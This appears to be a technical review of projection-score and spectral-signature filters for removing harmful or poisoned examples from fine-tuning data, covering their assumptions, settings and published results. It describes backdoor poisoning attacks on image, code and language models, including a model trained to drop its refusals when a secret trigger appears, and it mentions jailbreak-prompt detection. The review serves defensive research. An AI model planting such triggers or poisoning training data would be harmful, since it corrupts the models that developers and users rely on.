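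The third assumption fails if we stretch the benign points in the ten-point example vertically. The four points at (0, 1) and (0, −1) move to (0, 4) and (0, −4), and the other six stay where they are. The overall mean remains at (1, 0).

| Points | Number | Centred | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (0, 4) and (0, −4) | 4 | (−1, 4) and (−1, −4) | 16 | 8.5 |
| Benign (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
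| Benign (−1, 0) | 2 | (−2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful (5, 1) and (5, −1) | 2 | (4, 1) and (4, −1) | 1 | 8.5 |

The squared horizontal coordinates still add up to 44, but the squared vertical coordinates now add up to 4 × 16 + 2 × 1 = 66, so v_1 turns from horizontal to vertical. With k = 1, four benign points score 16 each and the harmful points score 1 each, so any threshold low enough to remove the harmful points also removes those four benign points. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5.

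The harmful points have not moved, and a vertical line at 3 still separates them perfectly from the benign ones. They would have to be more than about 6.2 units from the benign average, instead of 5, for v_1 to become horizontal again. The alignment condition would require 9.1 units, which is stricter than necessary in this example. In a text dataset, the vertical axis could separate code from conversation, with all the harmful examples in conversation.

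Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. In *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, Chang (1983) proved that for a mixture of two normal distributions, the components with the most variance do not necessarily carry the most information about which distribution a point came from. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) reran Chang's 15-dimensional simulation with 300 points and found no sign of the two clusters in the first two components. The clusters were visible only when the first component was combined with the last, which has the least variance.

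A developer with some labelled examples can test these assumptions before relying on the filter. They can estimate δ from the labelled sample, then use the estimate's dot products with v_1, ..., v_k to calculate the capture. They can also measure how widely the benign examples spread along the same directions. If only ten of 100 labelled examples are harmful, the estimate of δ will be rough.

### High capture with very few harmful examples

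Fang and colleagues measured the capture for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text, on three mixtures of benign and malicious prompts. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the mixtures.

| π | α_3 | α_5 | α_10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.67–0.75 | 0.80–0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.67–0.70 | 0.76–0.79 | 0.89–0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.85–0.96 | 0.92–0.99 |

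These values are far above chance, since ten directions in a 4,000-dimensional space would capture on average only 0.25% of a random δ. Fang and colleagues take the result as support for the score because a capture near 1 keeps the mean-shift term close to its maximum.

The values at π = 0.005 are surprisingly high, however. At that ratio, one of the mixtures has only six malicious prompts out of 1,281. By the alignment condition, those six would have to lie about 20 within-class standard deviations away to guarantee that v_1 points towards them. More likely, the benign prompts already vary along directions close to δ, since they differ from one another in subject, wording and kind of image, just as they differ from malicious prompts. Chance may also contribute, because an average of only six malicious prompts will differ from the benign average partly at random, and this random difference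 will lie mostly along the directions in which prompts vary most.

When benign variation produces the capture, the benign examples also spread widely along the captured directions. In the stretched example with k = 2, the subspace is the whole plane and α_2 is 1, but the harmful points tie with four benign points at 8.5. The harmful points still have the higher average score because the other four benign points score low. High capture means that the subspace keeps the difference between the classes. But the harmful examples' separation within the subspace depends on Δ and the benign spread there, and α_k measures neither.

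Capture rises with π, which suggests that larger malicious groups move the subspace. Between π = 0.005 and π = 0.05, α_3 rises from 0.57 to 0.94 on one mixture and from 0.56 to 0.89 on another. On the third, which combines jailbreak prompts with ordinary image captions, it rises only from 0.65 to 0.80.

The top direction of benign variation does not always favour harm in this way. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) examined 12 text models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. It compared δ, the direction from the average of 100 benign prompts to the average of 100 harmful ones, with v_1 for the benign prompts alone. The two were 82 degrees apart on average, so the benign v_1 captured only about 2% of δ. Ranking test prompts by their coordinate along δ gave a mean AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.665 along the benign v_1, even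 with the test labels used to choose the better of its two signs.

This test did not use the squared score and left harmful prompts out of the decomposition, so it shows the starting direction from which a harmful group would have to pull v_1. Llorente-Saguer also found that δ depends on how the embedding is computed. For the same layer and the same formatted prompts, using the last token gave a direction 73 degrees away from the one given by taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens. A capture measured with one kind of embedding may therefore not hold for another.

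### When the condition held: poisoned images

The clearest success for the top singular vector is still the 2018 experiment on image classifiers by Tran and colleagues. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They ran the attack described earlier on eight pairs of labels, such as planes and birds, adding 250 or 500 images marked with a pixel, an X or an L, so π was about 4.8% or 9.1% within the affected label.

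In the runs with reported singular values, adding marked plane images to the bird images raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding marked car images to the cat images raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. The new second singular values were 1,207 and 1,031, close to the old top values. The poisoned images had apparently created a new top direction and pushed the old one into second place.

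Their figures also make it possible to check the theory. The poisoned images moved the overall mean by 6.2 for the birds and 7.3 for the cats. This shift equals πΔ, and the singular values fit 500 added images, so Δ was about 68 and 81. The following comparison assumes that poisoned images vary no more than clean ones:

| | Planes labelled as birds | Cars labelled as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Variance added by the class difference | 384 | 539 |
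| Largest variance among clean images | 285 | 207 |
| Ratio | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Actual Δ | 68 | 81 |
| Δ required by 6σ²/π | 137 | 117 |

The class difference outweighed the clean variation in both runs, but the alignment condition requires a ratio of 2, which only the cat run met. Neither run came close to meeting the spectral separability condition. Yet the filter removed 493 of the 500 marked planes and all 500 marked cars. The formal conditions have to cover the worst possible distributions, and real embeddings can be much easier to filter.

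With 250 poisoned images, 57 planes and 24 cars remained after filtering. Nine of the 16 runs in the paper's main results had no poisoned images left, and no run that started with 500 had more than seven left. Classifiers retrained on the filtered data gave marked test images the attacker's label at a rate within one percentage point of that of a classifier trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues then made the test harder by merging cats and dogs into one label, "pets", which increased the variation among clean images. In eight runs they added marked cars to this label, and the filter removed all the marked cars. In eight more runs they added marked pets to the car label, and between zero and six survived per run. So the method tolerated one extra source of variation. However, cats and dogs differ less than the tasks in a fine-tuning set do, and the classifier had already learned to rely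 on the mark.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with fewer poisoned images and with several marks at once. They labelled trucks as deer and removed 1.5 times as many images as they had added, as in the 2018 paper. When they used two or three marks, they split the poisoned trucks into groups and gave each group its own coloured pixel.

| Poisoned images added | Removed, one mark | Removed, two marks | Removed, three marks |
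|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 471 | 172 | 147 |
| 250 | 103 | 9 | 0 |
| 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harmful group becomes too rare as you move down the table and loses its shared direction as you move across. Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to the third assumption, which did not hold because the clean images varied far more along v_1 than along the direction that separated them from the poisoned ones.

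The switch can be abrupt, as one would expect if v_1 jumps from one direction to another. In a different attack, the poisoned images did show deer, but they had a mark in each corner and small distortions that made them hard to classify. The filter removed all of these images when there were 250, but only one when there were 125.

In the run with 125 trucks and one mark, the filter discarded about 188 genuine deer and kept every poisoned truck. The classifier retrained on the remaining images labeled marked trucks "deer" 83% of the time, up from 63% without filtering. The result also depends on the classes. For nine other pairs of labels, again with one mark, the filter removed between 195 and 491 of the 500 poisoned images.

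Language models show the same dependence on the number of examples. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a model that another team had trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. They took embeddings at the start of the response for 313 harmful prompts, 313 similar benign prompts, and a set of harmful prompts with the trigger, then plotted them all along the first two principal components. The triggered prompts formed a separate group when there were 313 of them, about a third of the data, but not when there were ten, less than 2%. By the decomposition, going from 313 to ten makes the variance from the class difference about 14 times smaller, even though each triggered prompt is as far from the others as before.

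## Choosing the layer, the token, the number of directions and the threshold

The procedure requires choosing the layer and token that supply the embedding, the number of directions k, and the threshold τ. SAFT, HaloScope and VLMGuard compute their scores from unlabelled data, but each uses about 100 labelled examples to choose settings. SAFT uses them to choose k and τ, while HaloScope and VLMGuard also use them to choose the layer. Fang and colleagues describe VLMGuard as needing no labelled data at all, but this holds only for computing the scores.

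The published comparisons use different measures. Choi and colleagues report the AUROC of the projection score, while most of the figures for HaloScope and VLMGuard are AUROCs of a classifier trained on pseudo-labels, and that classifier can partly make up for a mediocre score. A gap of two or three points between neighbouring layers or values of k is also weak evidence that one is better, because it may be noise. When Du and colleagues increased their unlabelled data from 500 to 512 answers, the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.786, and a different random split of the data brought it back to 0.764.

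### The layer

Middle layers work best in all three methods. Choi and colleagues found that AUROC in Llama-2 rose until about layer 15 of 32 and then fell slightly. Du and colleagues got their best results from layers 8 to 14 of the same model, and Fang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The usual explanation is that early layers have not yet combined the words into an overall meaning, while the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

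Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used labels to train classifiers to recognise false answers, and compared the results across layers. The best layer was 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Always using the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer in each case. The middle layer is therefore a good default for a developer without labels. But the projection score may be more sensitive to the layer than these classifiers, because it needs a layer where the difference between the classes also dominates the variance.

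Middle layers can give poor results. Llorente-Saguer took the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens of a prompt and ranked prompts along the direction from benign to harmful. In three variants of a small Qwen2.5 model, the AUROC was below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20. A score based only on the angle between each embedding and a fitted direction, ignoring the embedding's length, stayed above 0.95 in the same layers. Differences in length may therefore have obscured information that was present in those layers. If the middle layers give poor results, scaling every embedding to length 1 is worth trying before rejecting them.

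Summing the scores from all layers works worse than using one good layer. In seven comparisons by Du et al. and Fang et al., summing lowered the AUROC every time, by 0.046 to 0.128. They attribute the drop to poor separation in the top and bottom layers. Differences in scale probably contribute too, because embedding norms usually grow in later layers. Doubling the norm of every embedding multiplies the unweighted score by four and the weighted score by eight, so a plain sum mostly reflects the layers with the largest norms.

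Lee and colleagues avoided both problems by averaging the predictions of classifiers from the five best layers, which were usually adjacent. This gave an AUROC of 0.954, barely above the 0.952 for a single layer. A projection filter could similarly average an example's rank across a few middle layers, but the gain would probably be small.

The developer also has to choose whether to take the vector from the output of the whole layer, of self-attention, or of the small network that follows self-attention. The whole layer's output worked best for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5-VL. For OPT-6.7B, the small network's output was better by 0.042 to 0.053, and for LLaVA, the self-attention output was better by 0.034 to 0.052. Du et al. and Fang et al. used the best location for each model in their main results, which probably makes those results a little optimistic.

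### The token

Choi and colleagues take the embedding at the start of the response because it separated harmful from benign examples better than the end of the response did. They state this without figures. Fang and colleagues, who classify prompts only, compared several positions:

| Source of the embedding | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token one third of the way through the prompt | 0.829 |
| Token two thirds of the way through | 0.851 |
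| Average over all tokens | 0.875 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.920 |

The two findings are more consistent than they seem, because the response starts directly after the prompt ends. At both positions, the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. Embeddings of earlier tokens can't reflect later text, and jailbreak prompts often put the harmful request near the end. A chat model trained to refuse harmful requests also has to begin either an answer or a refusal at this point, which may make harmful intent more prominent in the embedding.

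HaloScope uses the last token of the question and answer together, because whether a statement is true depends on the answer. The right token position depends on which part of the example determines the property being detected. SAFT's position suits datasets where harmful requests come with harmful answers, but scores taken there reflect almost nothing about the answer.

The developer should format every example with the same chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If half the dataset has a system message or a different closing marker, the embeddings can separate into two groups based on that difference. The developer also has to choose the layer, k and τ again after changing the token, because the new embeddings have different singular vectors.

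### The number of directions

In SAFT, using more directions made the filter worse. Choi and colleagues tested six values of k, the number of directions, on a dataset of 3,000 examples, 900 of them harmful. The last column is calculated from their precision and recall.

| k | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.687 | 54% | 59% | 982 |
| 2 | 0.671 | 47% | 66% | 1,259 |
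| 4 | 0.666 | 43% | 76% | 1,569 |
| 8 | 0.599 | 37% | 74% | 1,799 |
| 16 | 0.579 | 35% | 79% | 2,043 |
| 32 | 0.593 | 38% | 62% | 1,484 |

The higher recall at k = 16 comes largely from removing two thirds of the dataset. The filter's precision is 35%, compared with 30% for removing examples at random, and its F1 is 48%, compared with 46% for deleting the entire dataset. Choi and colleagues also found that small k worked better at every π from 0.1 to 0.3, and they considered only values of k from 1 to 4 in their main experiments.

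HaloScope and VLMGuard do best with a moderate number of directions, k. Du and colleagues tried 1 to 10 directions, Fang and colleagues tried 1 to 15, and in both cases a value inside the range worked better than either extreme.

The most important factor is probably how rare the harmful examples are. The class difference adds variance π(1 − π)Δ² along δ, which is 0.21Δ² at SAFT's π = 0.3 but only 0.005Δ² at VLMGuard's π = 0.005. This is 42 times less variance for the same gap, so δ is less likely to line up with v_1 and more likely to be spread over several later directions. The capture figures for VLMGuard fit this, because at π = 0.005 ten directions capture much more of δ than three do.

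HaloScope and VLMGuard also weight each direction by its singular value. The weights reduce the influence of the later directions, so choosing too large a k matters less. The small gains from weighting reported earlier come from these two methods. A developer who uses k = 1 can ignore the weights.

The choice of k also depends on the property being filtered. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained separate linear classifiers for different kinds of harm and compared their directions. In all but one layer of the main model, the classifiers pointed in almost the same direction, with a single direction accounting for at least 95% of their combined squared length. This makes a small k plausible for harm, but it doesn't show that the shared direction is v_1, because a classifier can use a direction in which the embeddings vary very little. For false answers,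 Lee and colleagues found that the direction between the class averages accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, so a filter with k = 1 could easily miss it.

### Evidence from poisoned code

The clearest test of k against π is in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that write one-sentence summaries of Python functions. An attacker plants a trigger, such as a useless line of code or a renamed variable, in some training functions and gives them all the same false summary. Without a filter, the trained model produced this summary for every test function with the trigger, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

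Previous studies of code usually set k = 10 and removed 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had poisoned. Le and colleagues tried 28 combinations of k, removal share and embedding model on nine attacks, and retrained the model each time to see whether the attack still worked. They conclude that the usual settings were suboptimal for six of the nine attacks. The best settings lowered the attack's success rate in five of those six, in one case from 100% to 4% and in another only from 100% to 99%. In the sixth, the attack failed completely under both the usual and the best settings. The best settings were picked after the results were known, so a developer who has to choose in advance should expect smaller reductions.

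When 1% of the data was poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on average after filtering with k from 1 to 3, but only 11% of the time with k from 10 to 50. Le and colleagues found smaller values of k slightly better when more of the data was poisoned. The attack then succeeded 76% of the time rather than 82% with 5% poisoned, and 90% rather than 92% with 10% poisoned, but both differences are well within the margins of error. The result at 1% is strong and fits the theory that a small group of examples creates only a minor direction, although the filter removed 10% or 15% of the data to catch the poisoned 1%.

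A developer who expects at least 10% of the data to be harmful should start with k = 1. If harmful examples are likely to make up 1% or less, it makes sense to test values around 10 as well.

### The threshold

A developer can set the threshold τ directly as a score or indirectly as the share of examples to remove. Choi and colleagues try 100 evenly spaced candidate thresholds between the lowest and highest scores in the labelled sample. (Their printed formula sets both ends of the range to the minimum, evidently by mistake.) One extreme score can make this scan too coarse. If the highest score is 100 times the 90th percentile, every candidate except the lowest removes about 10% of the sample or less. Using the labelled examples' own scores as candidates avoids this problem.

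The alternative is to remove a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest scores. This sets τ at a quantile of the scores, so removing 15% puts it at the 85th percentile. A fixed share adapts to the scale of the scores and requires no labels, but it does require a guess at π. In the code experiments, removing 15% instead of 10% lowered the average success rate of the attacks from 78% to 67%.

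Moving τ trades missed harmful examples against lost benign ones. Suppose a dataset has 300 harmful and 2,700 benign examples, and that v_1 points exactly from one class average to the other. Along v_1, both classes are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 2 apart. With k = 1, the filter then does the following:

| τ | Harmful removed | Benign removed | Precision | Harmful share of the remaining data |
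|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237 | 883 | 21% | 3% |
| 2.25 | 186 | 382 | 33% | 5% |
| 4 | 126 | 135 | 48% | 6% |
| 6.25 | 73 | 38 | 66% | 8% |

The best τ depends on the measure. F1 is highest at τ = 4, while balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful examples removed and the share of benign examples kept, is highest at 2.25. Fang and colleagues choose their threshold by balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight however rare harmful examples are. A low τ is reasonable when benign data is plentiful, but not when every benign example is hard to replace.

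The same trade-off appears in real data. When Choi and colleagues raised their chosen τ by 5%, 7% and 20%, the filter removed fewer examples and its precision rose. Lowering τ until the filter removed more than half of the data reduced the harmfulness score from 29.6 to 26.3. On VLMGuard's mixture with π = 0.1, the thresholded score flagged 213 of 1,417 prompts and caught 135 of the 142 malicious ones. At π = 0.005, it flagged 20 of 1,281 prompts and caught five of the six malicious ones, so precision fell from 63% to 25%.

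VLMGuard tolerates a much looser threshold than a deletion filter can, because its classifier can learn even when most of the prompts labelled malicious are benign. In the paper's tests of different quantiles, the final classifier's AUROC stayed above 0.90 even when the top 40% of prompts were pseudo-labelled as malicious, although only 0.5% were. A deletion filter that used the same threshold would remove 40% of the fine-tuning data.

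AUROC can be a poor guide for choosing the settings of a filter that removes only a few examples. Llorente-Saguer compared two labelled directions with nearly equal AUROCs, 0.982 and 0.975. With a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts, one caught 80% of harmful prompts and the other 71%. The top singular vector of the benign prompts caught fewer than 5% at that threshold. A developer who plans to remove 2% of a dataset should compare settings by their recall when 2% is removed.

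Le and colleagues found that recall correlated only weakly with how well the filter stopped the attacks (0.31), while the share of the remaining data that was clean correlated strongly (0.76). However, the definitions of the two measures imply that they always rank settings in the same order when the dataset and the number of removed examples are fixed. The clean share can only be more informative when the settings remove different numbers of examples or the datasets differ.

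### What 100 labels can settle

A random sample of 100 examples from a dataset with π = 0.1 contains about ten harmful ones, and anywhere from four to 16 would be unremarkable. If the filter catches six of ten, the estimated recall is 0.6, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.15

The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 96 harmful examples, which requires labeling a random sample of about 960. The share of benign examples that the filter removes is easier to estimate. With 90 benign examples and a true share of 20%, the standard error is 0.04.

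The AUROC is also uncertain. If the true value is 0.69, the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.10 with ten harmful and 90 benign examples, and about 0.06 with 30 harmful and 70 benign. SAFT's AUROC fell by 0.107 between k = 1 and k = 16, so a sample with ten harmful examples could miss even that difference. The comparison is somewhat more precise than these figures suggest, because both settings score the same examples and some of the error cancels. Such a sample would still be far too small to choose between k = 1 and k = 2.

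Searching many settings adds a bias on top of the noise. The combination that scores best on the labelled sample will usually look better there than it is, so the developer needs other labelled examples to estimate how well the filter works. Four values of k and 100 thresholds make 400 combinations, and trying each of 32 layers as well makes 12,800. Fixing the layer and token in advance and using the labels only to choose k and τ reduces the bias.

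A labelled sample doesn't have to contain harmful examples at the same rate as the dataset. With 50 of each class, the standard error of a recall of 0.6 falls to 0.07. The developer then has to recalculate precision for the real π:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

If the recall R is 0.6, the share of benign examples removed F is 0.2, and the share of examples that are harmful π is 0.1, the precision is 25%, compared with 75% in the balanced sample. Finding 50 harmful examples is difficult because it requires labeling about 500 random examples at π = 0.1. Taking them from a public dataset takes less labeling, but the settings may then suit that dataset's kind of harm.

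VLMGuard's validation set was probably enriched in this way. At π = 0.005, a random sample of 100 would contain no malicious prompts about 60% of the time, making it impossible to calculate an AUROC. Two of the three unlabelled mixtures contain only four and six malicious prompts, so the labelled set may well have contained more than either of them. With that many labels, a developer could also estimate δ directly instead of hoping that v_1 recovers it.

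### Starting values and warning signs

| Setting | Starting value | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The middle one | Labelled examples separate clearly better in layers far from the middle, or only after scaling embeddings to length 1 |
| Token | Last of the prompt or first of the response | Safe and unsafe answers to the same question get nearly equal scores, and the filter has to tell them apart |
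| k | 1, or about 10 if π is 1% or less | With a small k, labelled harmful examples score near zero; with a large k, precision falls towards π |
| Weights | None | With k above 1, weighting clearly raises recall on the labelled sample at the same removal share |
| τ | Removes about 1.5 times the estimated number of harmful examples | The examples just above τ are nearly all benign, or many of those just below it are harmful |
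| Labelled sample | At least 50 harmful examples | Leaving out a few labelled examples changes the best k or τ |

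## What filtering did in the fine-tuning experiments

The main test of the projection score on fine-tuning data is still the original one, which Choi and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. Filtering made the fine-tuned models less harmful in every setting they tried, although at π = 0.3 the filter missed two in five harmful examples. Part of the improvement probably came from training on less data. The model trained on filtered data was also safer than one trained only on examples labelled benign, which is hard to explain if the filter works only by removing harmful examples.

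### The 2024 results

Choi and colleagues built datasets of 3,000 BeaverTails pairs with π between 0.10 and 0.30. They fine-tuned two chat models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The BeaverTails moderation model then evaluated the fine-tuned models' answers to the BeaverTails test questions.

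The comparison included three alternatives: training on all the data, removing as many examples at random as the filter removed, and removing the examples that the model itself called harmful when asked. These are the harmfulness scores for Llama-2, averaged over three runs:

| π | No filter | Llama-2 as judge | Random removal | Projection score | Reduction from no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
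| 0.10 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 21.6% |
| 0.15 | 37.3 | 34.9 | 35.1 | 27.8 | 25.5% |
| 0.20 | 39.4 | 37.9 | 37.6 | 29.1 | 26.1% |
| 0.25 | 39.9 | 40.6 | 37.9 | 28.8 | 27.8% |
| 0.30 | 40.9 | 40.5 | 37.5 | 29.6 | 27.6% |

The filter reduced harmful answers by 5 to 9 points more than random removal did. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.9 points, so the gap is not noise. But random removal alone achieved between a sixth and a third of the filter's reduction. Filtering did not make the model safe, since more than a quarter of its answers were still harmful.

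Without a filter, Vicuna's harmfulness score was somewhat higher, at 40.5 to 44.1 for π up to 0.25. Filtering with the projection score lowered it at every ratio too.

In the paper's sample answers, Llama-2 fine-tuned on unfiltered data suggested false labels and couriers when asked how to get drugs past a border, while the version fine-tuned on filtered data replied that this is illegal without a prescription. When asked about arson, the latter called it a serious crime but also advised consulting a professional to do the burning "safely and legally".

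Filtering barely changed the helpfulness scores. BLEURT was 0.498 to 0.526 with the filter and 0.504 to 0.508 without it, while ROUGE-L was 0.145 to 0.150 with the filter and 0.150 to 0.154 without it. Choi and colleagues conclude that the filter does not compromise helpfulness, but these measures may not be sensitive enough to detect a loss, since all the methods compared scored within about 0.03 of each other on BLEURT regardless of which examples they removed. The filter discards more than a fifth of the benign examples, so developers who fine-tune a model to teach it a skill should measure that skill.

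*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports fine-tuning experiments that found no linear subspace of weights or activations that captures safety alone. It concludes that projection and filtering defences are unlikely to suppress harm without a comparable loss of usefulness. This finding does not rule out SAFT, because a data filter needs only a rough ranking of examples, not a subspace devoted to safety. However, BLEURT scores do not settle whether filtering with SAFT makes a model less useful.

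Harmfulness fell in all 14 BeaverTails categories at π = 0.30. The largest drops (48% to 49%) were in controversial political topics and in terrorism and organised crime, and the smallest was in privacy violations. The paper gives the categories of the test questions but not of the removed examples. The filter may have found political and terrorism examples more easily, or fine-tuning may change the model's behaviour more on some topics than on others.

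Another test used 3,000 random dialogues from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train assistants on human preferences. Nobody knew what share of these dialogues was harmful. The 100 labelled examples and the test questions still came from BeaverTails.

| Training data | Harmfulness score | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.70 | 0.462 |
| Llama-2 as judge | 17.57 | 0.451 |
| Random removal | 16.28 | 0.473 |
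| Projection score | 14.79 | 0.484 |

Removing examples at random achieved 62% of the filter's reduction here. The 1.5-point gap between the two is smaller than some of the standard deviations in the BeaverTails experiments, and the paper doesn't report the spread of these scores. The result is therefore weak evidence that the filter works on other data.

### Counting the examples

At π = 0.30 and k = 1, a recall of 58.9% and a precision of 54.0% correspond to the following numbers:

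| | Harmful | Benign | Total | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 900 | 2,100 | 3,000 | 30% |
| Removed | 530 | 452 | 982 | 54% |
| Kept | 370 | 1,648 | 2,018 | 18% |

The filter removed 982 examples. Removing that many at random would have eliminated about 295 harmful ones, and the filter eliminated 235 more. It cut the share of harmful examples by two fifths, but it also removed almost one benign example for every harmful one.

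The number of harmful examples left in the data cannot explain the filtered model's low score. Filtering left 370 harmful examples, more than the 300 in the whole unfiltered dataset at π = 0.10. They also made up a larger share of the training data, 18% instead of 10%. Yet the model trained on the filtered data scored 29.6, lower than the 35.2 for the model trained on the unfiltered data. The main experiments allowed k up to 4, so the 29.6 may come from a filter with slightly different counts, but with k = 4 the harmful share would still be 15%.

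### Safer than training on benign data alone

Choi and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on only the benign-labelled examples in the π = 0.30 dataset, to imitate a perfect filter. This model scored 32.0, 2.4 points worse than the model trained on the projection filter's output.

The difference between 29.6 and 32.0 is probably real, though chance could account for some of it. The 29.6 has a standard deviation of 0.8 over three runs, but the paper gives none for the 32.0.

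Choi and colleagues suggest that some examples labelled benign also make the model less safe, and that their filter removes these too. Other researchers have found such examples in ordinary instruction data. The effect could be large in BeaverTails, because 32% is a very high score for a Llama-2 model that has seen no examples labelled harmful. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained the same chat model on clean data for five narrow tasks, such as writing database queries, and it then gave harmful answers to at most 0.9% of 700 harmful BeaverTails questions. In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-2 model first on safe answers and then on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With no harmful examples, it scored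 1.3 according to the BeaverTails moderation model.

The benign part of BeaverTails is the likely cause. Training on acceptable answers to provocative questions may teach a cautious chat model to answer similar questions that it would otherwise refuse.

A related explanation is that the filter may remove whole topics. SAFT's score hardly depends on the answer, so when a question scores high, the filter removes its safe answers along with its unsafe ones. If the 452 benign pairs it removed mostly answer the most provocative questions, removing them would preserve more of Llama-2's original refusals. This explanation fits the method better than the idea that the filter recognises subtly damaging answers.

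Training for four epochs on 2,018 examples instead of 3,000 takes a third fewer steps, so the model changes less. Random removal leaves the harmful share at 30%, so fewer steps are the obvious reason for its drop from 40.9 to 37.5. Fewer steps don't explain why the filtered model beat the benign-only model, which trained on about 2,100 examples, only 4% more than the filtered model.

Noisy labels must affect the results somewhat, since BeaverTails annotators disagreed on almost one judgment in five. The benign-only data contains some harmful answers, and some of the 370 missed examples are harmless. But for noise to reverse the ranking, the filter would have to correctly classify examples that were mislabeled, and there is little reason to expect that from a filter with an AUROC of 0.69. The moderation model learned from the same labels and also makes errors. If its error rate were the same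 for both fine-tuned models, the ranking would not change, but it might wrongly pass more of the filtered model's answers as safe because of their style, for example if they contain more disclaimers.

An experiment with five training sets could separate these explanations:

| Set | Contents | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Benign examples, minus 452 chosen at random | 0 | 1,648 |
| B | Benign examples, minus the 452 that the filter removed | 0 | 1,648 |
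| C | Benign examples, minus 452 others on the same topics | 0 | 1,648 |
| D | Everything the filter kept | 370 | 1,648 |
| E | The benign examples in D, plus 370 random harmful ones | 370 | 1,648 |

Every model should train for the same number of steps. If B produces a safer model than A, the filter's choice of benign examples matters. If C's model is as safe as B's, topic explains the improvement, and the filter isn't specifically detecting damaging examples. The gap between D and B measures the harm from the examples the filter missed, and the gap between E and D shows whether the missed examples are less harmful than average.

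People should also relabel the 452 removed benign examples and check a sample of the models' answers. It would also help to have Llama-2's score before any fine-tuning, which the paper omits. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, about eight runs per set would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference.

*Follow the Gradient* includes a control of this kind on a much larger dataset. It removed a random 20% of Tulu 3, fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with three random seeds each, and attacked them by appending an optimised string of characters to harmful requests. After random removal, the attack's success rate went from 47.7% to 52.0% on one model, 38.0% to 40.0% on another, and 48.3% to 48.0% on the third. Training on less data did not make these models safer. About 750,000 examples remained after the removal, so the benefit in SAFT's experiments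 may be specific to small datasets.

### SAFT in later papers

No one appears to have independently rerun SAFT on newer models. The closest is a comparison by Hu and colleagues, who list SAFT and a language-model judge as baselines for fine-tuning on SST2. They report harmfulness scores of 27.6 for SAFT and 35.2 for the judge at π = 0.1, and 29.6 and 40.5 at π = 0.3. All four scores match the Llama-2 results in the 2024 paper to the decimal, although the benign data is completely different. Hu and colleagues probably took the scores from that paper, so the comparison does not count as a replication.

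The SST2 task would have been a good place to test a filter. In Hu and colleagues' unfiltered runs, harmfulness rose from 1.3 with no harmful examples to 33.7 at π = 0.1 and 61.7 at π = 0.2. In SAFT's experiments, tripling the number of harmful examples from 300 to 900 raised the score by only 5.7 points. A filter can reduce harmfulness far more when the benign data is ordinary, and catching harmful examples matters more there.

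Hu and colleagues criticise SAFT for making a yes-or-no decision about each example, because every error then either discards a benign example or keeps a harmful one at full weight. Their method gives each example a weight and adjusts it during training. It also trains on 1,000 safe answers to harmful questions, which SAFT doesn't use. At π = 0.3 it scored 1.2. With the safe answers but not the weights, it scored 11.2, so most of the protection seems to come from adding safe examples. A developer who can obtain such examples should try adding them before, or alongside, any filter.

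*Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) also includes a baseline called SAFT in its comparisons on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-2-13B. The fine-tuning data there is Alpaca with no harmful examples added, so the comparisons do not test whether a filter can find them.

### Moderation models and judges

Using Llama-2 as the judge was a weak baseline. It lowered harmfulness by at most 2.4 points and raised it at π = 0.25. The question put to the judge did not define harm. The comparison was also uneven, because the projection filter had 100 labelled examples for choosing its settings and the judge had none. Choi and colleagues could have ranked the dialogues by the probability of the answer "Yes" and used the same labels to choose a threshold. This might also have stopped Vicuna from discarding nearly everything.

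Newer judges do much better. Yang and colleagues tested five moderation tools, all available by 2024, on 1,500 harmful BeaverTails pairs. GPT-4o caught the most (74%), followed by WildGuard (72%), Llama Guard 2 (57%), ShieldGemma (51%), and OpenAI's moderation service (40%). SAFT's recall of 59% is about the same as Llama Guard 2's.

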